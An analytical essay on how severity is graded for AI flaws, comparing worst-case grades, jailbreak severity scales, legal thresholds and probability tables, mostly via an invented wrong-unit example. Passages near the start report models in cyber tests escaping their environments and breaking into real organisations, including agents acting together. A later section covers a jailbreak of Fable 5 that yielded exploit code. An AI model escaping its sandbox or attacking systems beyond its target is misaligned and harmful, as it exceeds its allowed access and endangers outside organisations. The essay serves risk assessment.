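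Suppose a grader had been asked beforehand to grade a model's tendency to attack more than its assigned target, and had assumed the environment was closed. Under that "test only" assumption, the worst credible outcome would have been a spoiled test and some wasted staff time, which belongs at the bottom of any scale. If the model can reach a real organisation's live database, the worst credible outcome depends on what the database holds, and could be the theft of thousands of people's private records.

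The companies may never have written down a "test only" grade, but Anthropic's precautions are consistent with one. During the tests, the models kept their safety training but ran without the monitoring and automatic filters that Anthropic normally uses for public releases. The assumption that the tests were closed made the possible harm look small, and it also gave people a reason to leave out barriers that would have helped once the assumption failed.

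Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and notified the three organisations on 27 July. It responded within days of starting to read them, but the earliest case was already about three months old.

In OpenAI's incident, agents working together left the company's internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Researcher Eric Wallace, quoted by News Anyway, described agents that launched collective attacks on internal and outside services. A grade for one agent in one closed test would have missed the possibility of a group acting together outside that test.

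Graders can avoid this mistake by treating isolation as a barrier that sometimes fails, instead of as a fact about the setting. Three cases in 141,000 tests is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million tests would lead to about 21 intrusions, so an attack on a real organisation would exceed a threshold of one expected case a year. The estimate is rough because a shared configuration mistake can produce several cases at once, and repairing it should lower the rate. A failure of the test environment also doesn't always harm an outsider. In a separate test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions on its environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

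Warg and colleagues' work on automated cars suggests why such assumptions are especially fragile for AI agents. When a human drives, engineers can use statistics on how often drivers meet a given situation. An automated car's own decisions affect which situations it meets, so its exposure depends partly on its design, and a grader who treats exposure as a given may reason circularly. Similarly, an agent that can choose its own steps may end up in a context the grader did not describe.

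### One flaw in many products

A grade can be correct for every deployment and still miss most of the harm. Suppose 5,000 hotels and restaurants use ordering agents built on the model that confuses units, and each business loses $20,000 a year to wrong orders. The US military's system-safety standard puts a loss below $100,000 in its lowest category, so each of the 5,000 graders is right to choose "negligible". Together the businesses lose $100 million a year, which is ten times the standard's threshold for a catastrophic loss. Taking the highest of the 5,000 grades wouldn't help, because they are all "negligible".

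Harms can also happen at the same time. In the invented clinics, ten patients a year die from separate errors. Suppose instead that most years have no deaths, but about once every twenty years a faulty update makes the model write the wrong unit in thousands of clinics on the same morning, and 200 patients die before anyone withdraws the update. The average is still ten deaths a year, but the chance of more than 100 deaths in one year rises from practically zero to about 5%. The two patterns would fall on different levels of Saeri and colleagues' severity scale, which separates harms below and above 100 casualties.

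The credibility threshold also determines whether this example counts. The formula used earlier would leave out a disaster expected once in twenty years, because it requires at least one expected case a year. EUROCONTROL's lifetime test would include it for a system that runs for thirty years. A grader who uses an annual threshold therefore needs a lower one for errors that share a cause.

In speech recognition, a flaw could spread between products. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers trained other models, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so Whisper's defects can carry over to them. A call centre that uses one of these models might grade its errors without knowing that a hospital's software has the same weakness.

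The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to count related computer incidents together if they have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in the EU AI Act or in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, so they added one to their own procedure. In their example, users of the AI model Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour at the peak of one incident. They judge that each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale and that the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5.

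Grouping the incidents didn't fully solve the problem, however. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither the images nor the psychological harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any one category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The higher rating for the images therefore depended on the assessors' overall judgement.

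Warg and colleagues propose a way to build the total into the method. For each class of harm, such as deaths or severe injuries, a company sets a limit on how often that harm may occur. It then sorts every possible incident into types, without gaps or overlaps, and estimates how often each type leads to each class of harm. For every class *v*, the sum over all incident types *k* has to stay below the limit:

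Σ *f_vk* < *F_v*

*f_vk* is how often incidents of type *k* cause harm of class *v*, and *F_v* is the limit for that class. If the limit for the invented model were one death a year across all its uses, expected deaths from the clinics alone would be ten times the limit, even though each clinic's share is only 0.001 a year. Splitting the clinics into smaller groups wouldn't change the total.

A limit like this needs good estimates and someone responsible for staying within it. Warg and colleagues could point to research and national traffic databases for the estimates, although the figures in their examples are made up. A carmaker also knows which system it is putting on the road. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to divide the limit among thousands of customers and find out when one had used up its share.

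### Is the error systematic?

Some of these errors can only understate the risk, so they don't cancel out over many grades. Splitting a situation can lower its exposure rating but can't raise it, and leaving out harm in other deployments can only make the total look smaller. New users may be in safer or more dangerous settings than the grader had in mind, but only the more dangerous ones can raise a worst-case grade. We can't tell from this how often graders make these errors, or whether cautious habits elsewhere make up for them.

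Incentives may also push grades down, since the people who grade a flaw often work for the company that has to pay to fix it. Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020), in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, quote an earlier study of carmakers. It says that higher integrity levels demand much more rigorous engineering, so the industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values" (ASIL is the standard's name for the integrity level) to keep costs down. The study calls this an inherent bias that can sometimes make ratings inconsistent. This account of motives is plausible, but it doesn't include a count of how many ratings were too low.

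ISO 26262 also requires engineers to choose the higher class when they have reasonable doubt about severity, exposure or controllability, which can reduce understatement. The rule helps only if engineers admit their doubt, and a company that wants a cheaper design may not encourage them to.

Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI. Developers are usually the first to see that something dangerous has happened, such as a model helping a user with a weapon, but they have the least incentive to report it. People who could assess the resulting harm often don't know about the event that caused it. Anthropic's review is a partial counterexample. The company searched its own records, told two organisations about intrusions they had not noticed, and published what it found. This shows that companies can report such events despite their incentives, though one case doesn't change those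 incentives.

The title of Gomez and colleagues' paper refers to "systematic under-detection", where "systematic" describes patterns written into the rules. For example, SB 53 and the AI Act mostly don't require a company to report a danger it has seen until harm has occurred. Readers can check this in the text of the laws. It is harder to tell how many serious incidents the rules miss in practice, and the paper's ten hand-picked cases can't show that.

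Counting known cases wouldn't settle the matter either, because people mostly hear about grades that were too low. If a company grades a harmless flaw too high, it does some unnecessary engineering that no newspaper reports. Some low grades also stay hidden because nobody connects the harm with the flaw, as might happen when a hospital tool erases the recording, and nobody knows whether these hidden low grades outnumber the hidden high ones.

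Context can also lower a grade for good reasons, as it does for a product that never calls the faulty part of a software library. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* makes a more debatable argument. Some hazards in that study were rated level C, mostly because cars spend so much time on city roads and highways. The paper argues that this rating was too high for a hazard that requires high speed on a city road, because speed limits and corners make such speeds rare there. This is a fair use of context because the harm requires speed, so the narrower situation would pass Kemmann's test.

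The paper also argues, less convincingly, that engineers should consider how rarely the malfunction itself occurs. Kemmann explains that the rating procedure deliberately leaves out the failure rate because the integrity level determines how much work engineers must do to make failures rare. If they use the rarity of failures to justify a lower level, they may skip the work meant to make failures rare. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving the hypothetical wrong-unit flaw a low grade because the model seldom makes the error, then using that grade as a reason not to test new versions for it.

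A company could get better evidence by taking a few hundred old context-anchored grades and having outsiders regrade the same flaws without seeing the first grades or knowing what happened later. The outsiders would need current information on how customers use the model. If their grades were higher in most of the cases where the two differed, that would suggest a consistent bias, though it wouldn't show which group was right. Security researchers have already compared software companies' scores with those in the US government's database in this way. Without such a comparison for AI, "systematically" fairly describes how some of the errors work, but not yet how often AI graders make them.

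### Reopening a grade

Defenders of context-anchored grades can reply that a grade need not be final. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how data collected later can lead engineers to update an initial integrity level. A developer could likewise give the invented flaw a low grade while only pupils use the model, then raise the grade when the first clinic signs up.

This works only if somebody notices that the clinic is using the model. OpenAI could see new customers of its own service, though usage data has gaps, but many people run Whisper on their own computers. Burke and Schellmann reported that one version was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 4.2 million times in a month. A developer that publishes a model for download has to find out about new uses from customers, journalists or researchers. If it can't rely on them, it should grade the flaw as if someone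 will use the model in the dangerous setting.

The developer also needs to decide in advance which changes reopen the grade, such as a new profession among the users, an agent that starts acting without approval, a new version of the model, or more customers than the written assumptions specify. For harms that are always present at a low level, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in their rate, severity or distribution. That requires an agreed baseline, but they point out that companies' current disclosures are single snapshots that use different definitions. Companies that set their own baselines without outside scrutiny could come to differ in what they treat as normal.

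Someone other than the product's owner should be able to demand a review, because an owner with an incentive to grade low also has an incentive to leave old grades alone. Hospitals, outside researchers and regulators could have this right. The developer would then have to answer within a fixed time and give its reasons, which another grader could check.

A higher grade must also lead to a repair that reaches the people at risk. When OpenAI improved Whisper in late 2023, customers who sent recordings to its service got the improvement, but anyone who had downloaded an older copy would have had to replace it. Developers who had trained models on Whisper's transcripts would have had to test those models and perhaps retrain them.

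Even a well-run review takes time. In the hypothetical clinics with ten deaths a year, two or three people would die during a three-month delay, but the higher grade could still prevent most of the later deaths. In the faulty-update example, 200 people die within days, before anyone could reopen the grade. The developer would have to account for that possibility in the first grade, while all the known uses are still harmless.

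## Would other kinds of grade avoid the problem?

A worst-credible-outcome grade depends on how far an error's consequences can extend, which for a general-purpose model depends on who is using it. Graders could instead ask what a flaw lets people do that they couldn't already do, whether the harm exceeds a threshold set by law, or how likely each level of harm is.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

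Added capability became a practical question in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a single jailbreak.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

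Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the government's decision to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. If this account is right, officials worried that the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking skills had failed, but this is Anthropic's description of the government's motives. The law firm Steptoe adds that reporting tied the order to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

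Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had given nobody anything new. Its staff found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that it lists as tested on the exploit code could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the episode involved only routine defensive work, which falls among the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic accepted that a government may need to block an unsafe release, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", as IT Brief UK quotes the company.

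Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and five of the eight models were its own. Still, anyone with the Amazon report and access to the same models could repeat the comparison, which most judgments about credibility don't allow. The government may also have had other reasons, since Mishcon de Reya describes a months-long, escalating dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

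Both sides could have been right, because they were asking different questions. An unblocked model of this kind could credibly contribute to a devastating cyberattack, even though this particular jailbreak may have added nothing to what attackers already had. Anthropic said afterwards that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

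### Grading a jailbreak by what it adds

Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one before. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
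- Breadth is how many different attacks the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

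If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how public or easy the technique is. Otherwise the total sets the minimum level. Graders can assign a higher level, for example when a narrow technique has revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with examples in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in a widely used logging library, at different dates. The model does the same thing each time, but the capability gain differs. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the vulnerability, the gain is large. Today every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two other examples from the draft: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds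 of attack gets CJS-4, and an attack taken from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, later proposed a similar scale for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scale's four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
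|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | Abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly skilled person to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
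| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the two capability scores as severity and the other two as likelihood. Anthropic's draft adds all four into a total it calls severity, although how easily an attacker can find a technique doesn't affect how bad the resulting harm is. Separating severity from likelihood also makes a grade easier to check, because graders who disagree can see which one they disagree about.

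Simply adding the scores would rank some jailbreaks in the wrong order on either scale. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak that gives an attacker the full power of the model but is narrow, awkward and hidden would total 3, while one that gives a slight advantage but is broad, easy and public would total 10. The Forum makes capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should prevent the worst of these errors. Anthropic relies on its graders to raise a score that looks too low.

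Neither scale is final. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws. During that time, trained scorers often gave the same flaw different grades. Jailbreak graders could similarly disagree about what words such as "novice" and "existing tools" mean.

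### Why added capability limits the grade

These scales avoid much of the trouble with grading by worst credible outcome because graders compare what an attacker can do with and without the jailbreak, and don't have to follow the consequences to their end. A power cut may be a credible result of a jailbreak, but it doesn't raise the grade if the attacker could have caused it with a tool already on the market. This is close to Hansson's test of alternative causes, under which a bad outcome doesn't count against an action if it is just as likely without the action.

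The comparison also spreads grades out, because nearly every jailbreak of a capable model could contribute to something terrible, but many add nothing. Jailbreaks that score zero can still be harmful, and the Forum says companies should handle them under their usage policies and the standard ratings for software flaws.

### A baseline that other companies move

The drawback of this comparison is that a grade can change even when the jailbreak does not. A zero from 2026 and a zero from 2028 would represent different levels of danger, so nobody could use a series of grades to tell whether models were becoming safer.

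A series of small gains can also add up to a large one. In a hypothetical case, each new model lets attackers complete 20% more intrusions than existing tools do, and competitors catch up before the next release. Graders might reasonably rate each gain as low, but after ten releases attackers would complete about six times as many intrusions as at the start. A second score measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, would show the increase.

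The grade also depends on rivals' choices. Once one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the grade for jailbreaks of every other company's models can drop to zero, because attackers could use that model instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models, and its subtitle calls frontier AI "Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The low grade accurately describes the attacker's options, but it gives companies a poor incentive, since each company's failures look less serious as its competitors' safeguards get worse. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when deciding what to block. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so it can block less as those models improve.

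The scores also require good information about what attackers know. A zero for discoverability assumes that the person who found the technique could report it quietly and did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5, but other people may still know a technique that someone reports in confidence.

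### Errors that nobody exploits

The two jailbreak scales were designed for misuse, and they don't transfer easily to accidents. In the invented wrong-unit example, the model writes grams instead of milligrams and ten people a year die. There is no attacker, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the error is graded CJS-0. Anthropic never meant the scale for such errors, but a company that used it as its only measure of severity would miss them.

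Graders could adapt the idea by asking how much harm the model adds to what would have happened without it. Suppose the model makes 100,000 wrong-unit errors a year in clinics, and each such error, whether made by the model or a clinician, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death. If clinicians writing the same notes would have made 40,000 errors, the model adds six deaths a year. If they would have made 150,000, the model prevents five deaths a year and its added harm is negative.

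That sum helps a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but it is the wrong one for grading the flaw. A model that saves five lives a year on balance still writes wrong doses that lead to ten deaths, and its developer could prevent most of them by fixing the units. The fair comparison is with the same model after the flaw is repaired. Measured that way, the added harm is ten deaths a year, but to reach that figure the grader must still estimate how often the error happens in clinics and how often it kills. Grading accidents by added harm therefore still requires knowing the context.

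### Fixed thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly used numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. Both figures also appear in Gomez and colleagues' analysis. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought its wording close to California's.

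The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, contains no such number. Companies define their own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The Code singles out four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. METR (2025), a research organisation, published a model safety framework based mainly on the Code, with example language and placeholder sections for companies to complete. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and set different risk thresholds.

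A fixed number, such as 50 casualties, is easy to check after the harm has happened, but beforehand the grader still has to decide whether 50 casualties are credible. SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm, which is the looser of the two verbs graders have to choose between. The law also covers only certain routes to the harm: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

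SB 53 also contains a small version of the added-capability test. It excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a public source, unless that source is another foundation model (a large model that companies adapt to many uses). So a competitor's chatbot with weak safeguards doesn't lower California's baseline, though it would under the jailbreak scales.

The hypothetical wrong-unit flaw falls outside the law because its ten deaths a year are fewer than 50 and happen in separate incidents, and an honest mistake about units isn't one of the listed routes. Even the faulty update that kills 200 patients in one morning probably wouldn't involve a listed route. The threshold avoids saturation at the top of the scale, but only by putting nearly every flaw below the threshold, where it can't rank them.

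Gomez and colleagues give a more realistic example of a harm that would not qualify. A data breach might affect 10,000 people and cause documented psychological harm, yet fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They prefer the graduated thresholds in the EU's rules for financial firms, which include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two member states involved, and losses above €100,000. A firm can measure all of these from its own records.

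The AI Act has the opposite weakness, since its threshold is low but hard to measure. A single death or an infringement of Union law that protects fundamental rights can make an event a serious incident. To detect an infringement, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what breaks each one, and find signs of a breach in its data. Gomez and colleagues also point out that developers have no way to measure when harm to somebody's health becomes "serious".

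### Rules that wait for harm

A threshold for actual harm is of little use when a dangerous event leads to harm later and somewhere else. Gomez and colleagues, who assessed the rules as of April 2026, use the example of someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as treating such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage. The developer could know about the theft within a day and never learn what the thief did with the model.

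SB 53 has one trigger that mostly avoids this problem. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The EU's Code of Practice is also stricter than the Act on this point, because it asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within days.

Gomez and colleagues would add more such triggers when three conditions hold:

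1. There is little time to intervene.
2. Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does.
3. Nobody can see both the dangerous event and the harm that follows.

Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Their own procedure requires immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, if an AI system helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights are stolen, or if its developer loses control of it.

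This solves the stopping problem for those events, because nobody needs to estimate how many people a smallpox case might infect before reporting it. But the list has to be short, because if it included every event that could credibly kill somebody, reports would pile up just as top grades do. It also can't include flaws that nobody has thought to name, and a wrong unit would seem out of place on the same list as smallpox.

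Automatic triggers still require some judgment. Gomez and colleagues' procedure discarded an alleged ricin plot before reaching the trigger for weapons, because the case failed the test of whether AI was a cause. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology.

### Two grades side by side

A grader could also keep the worst credible outcome but publish two grades, one context-free and one anchored to a context. The developer of the invented model might record "a death, if nobody checks the dose" as the context-free grade, and each company that builds on the model would add a grade for its own product. The homework assistant would then be listed with a death and 4A, the clinic software with a death and 1D, and the hotel's ordering agent with a death and 3B.

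Microsoft's two ratings for software flaws and the version labels on CVSS scores already separate a general worst case from other information in this way. A large gap between the grades, as with the homework assistant, means that the low grade depends heavily on its assumptions, so those assumptions are worth checking. If a school starts using the assistant in chemistry lessons, its staff can immediately see how much worse the error could become.

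The context-free grade also suits decisions about whom to notify of a flaw, because a notice takes little effort and every customer should know that the model confuses units. The context-anchored grade suits decisions about how fast each company should repair its product.

Publishing two grades doesn't fix the problems with either one. The context-free grade can still saturate, and the anchored grade can still rest on a context that has changed. People can also quote whichever grade suits them, so companies should write down beforehand which grade they will use for each decision. Neither grade reflects the total loss across customers. If 5,000 hotels each lose $20,000 a year, the context-free grade describes a rare death and the anchored grade describes a negligible loss to one hotel, but the combined loss is $100 million a year.

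### A probability for every level

The last alternative is to consider several outcomes instead of choosing one. Bijan Elahi, a medical-device safety specialist, describes such a method in his textbook *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*. For each harm, the assessor assigns a probability to each of five severity classes, from negligible to fatal.

Recording a probability for each severity class handles the small cut that could turn into a fatal infection. In an invented set of 100,000 infected cuts, 90,000 heal on their own, 9,900 need antibiotics, 99 put the patient in hospital and one is fatal. The assessor records all four results, so nobody has to argue about whether a death is credible. The rough edge that caused the cut no longer gets the same grade as a pacemaker that stops, because most of the pacemaker's probability is in the fatal class.

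The 2025 framework *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which applies methods from nuclear power and aerospace, also has assessors judge likelihood across a set of harm severity levels. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey similarly spread 100 points over five levels.

The figures for the invented wrong-unit flaw already exist. The table uses the first four levels of Saeri and colleagues' scale and 100 million errors a year. The limits in the fourth column are invented, except the last, which is based on 2001 guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Under that guidance, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if the chance of one is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

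| Level | Harm | Expected cases a year | Highest acceptable number a year | Cases divided by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | A wasted meal | 1 million | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Minor | A loss of $50,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Substantial | A death | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Severe | More than 100 deaths | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 5 |

The deaths exceed their limit by the largest factor, so they set the priority, as they would under EUROCONTROL's arithmetic. But the mass poisoning, which the cut-off of one expected case a year excluded, exceeds its own limit by a factor of five. If the true figure were a little more than twice the estimate, the poisoning would set the priority instead. The British criterion was written for a single industrial activity, so a model used worldwide might deserve a looser one, but someone would have to argue for that openly.

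Recording the whole distribution has other advantages. The figures change gradually as use grows, whereas a worst-case grade stays the same and then jumps. At 1 million errors a year, every count is a hundred times smaller, and all four are below their limits. Assessors can also add up the counts from different deployments, so dividing the clinics into smaller groups doesn't hide any deaths.

The table can also distinguish separate deaths from simultaneous ones. The hypothetical faulty update that kills 200 patients about once every twenty years belongs in the severe row at 0.05 cases a year, which is 250 times the limit.

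All of this depends on the probabilities, which are invented here and would be guesses for most real models. If the chance of a death per error could be a hundred times higher or lower, the ten deaths become a range from 0.1 to 1,000, and the table should show that range. The highest level has the least data. The table has no row for the catastrophic level because nobody has described a route to it. If an assessor added one with a chance of one in a million "to be safe", that invented figure could outrank the ten deaths if the limit for that level was strict enough.

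Assessors would also need to do this for every flaw, and many software teams don't have time to adjust even one score. Rounding each count to the nearest power of ten would be quicker and would probably lose little accuracy, given how uncertain the estimates are. The limits would still depend on a choice about how many wasted meals or lost dollars matter as much as a death, though a single worst-case grade depends on the same choice without stating it.

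### The wrong unit under each rule

The table applies each rule to the invented flaw at 100 million errors a year. The clinician row uses an invented figure of 40,000 for the errors clinicians would have made without the model.

| Rule | Result for the wrong-unit flaw | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible outcome, no context named | A death | Ten are expected each year, above the cut-off of one |
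| Anthropic's jailbreak scale | CJS-0 | No attacker gains anything, so scoring stops |
| Frontier Model Forum's framework | 0 for capability gain | The error gives no new ability to attack |
| Added harm, compared with clinicians working without the model | Six deaths a year | Clinicians confuse units too |
| Added harm, compared with the same model after a repair | Ten deaths a year | The repair would prevent them |
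| SB 53 | Below the threshold | Separate deaths, fewer than 50, by a route the law doesn't list |
| EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident | No grade for the flaw; a death can count once it has happened | The definition covers harm that has occurred |
| Gomez and colleagues' automatic triggers | Not triggered | No weapon, stolen weights or loss of control |
| Paired grades | Homework: a death and 4A. Clinic notes: a death and 1D. Ordering agent: a death and 3B | The context-free grade stays the same and the anchored one follows the product |
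| A probability for every level | 1 million wasted meals, 1,000 losses of $50,000, ten deaths and 0.001 mass poisonings a year | Every level is recorded, and the deaths are furthest over their limit |
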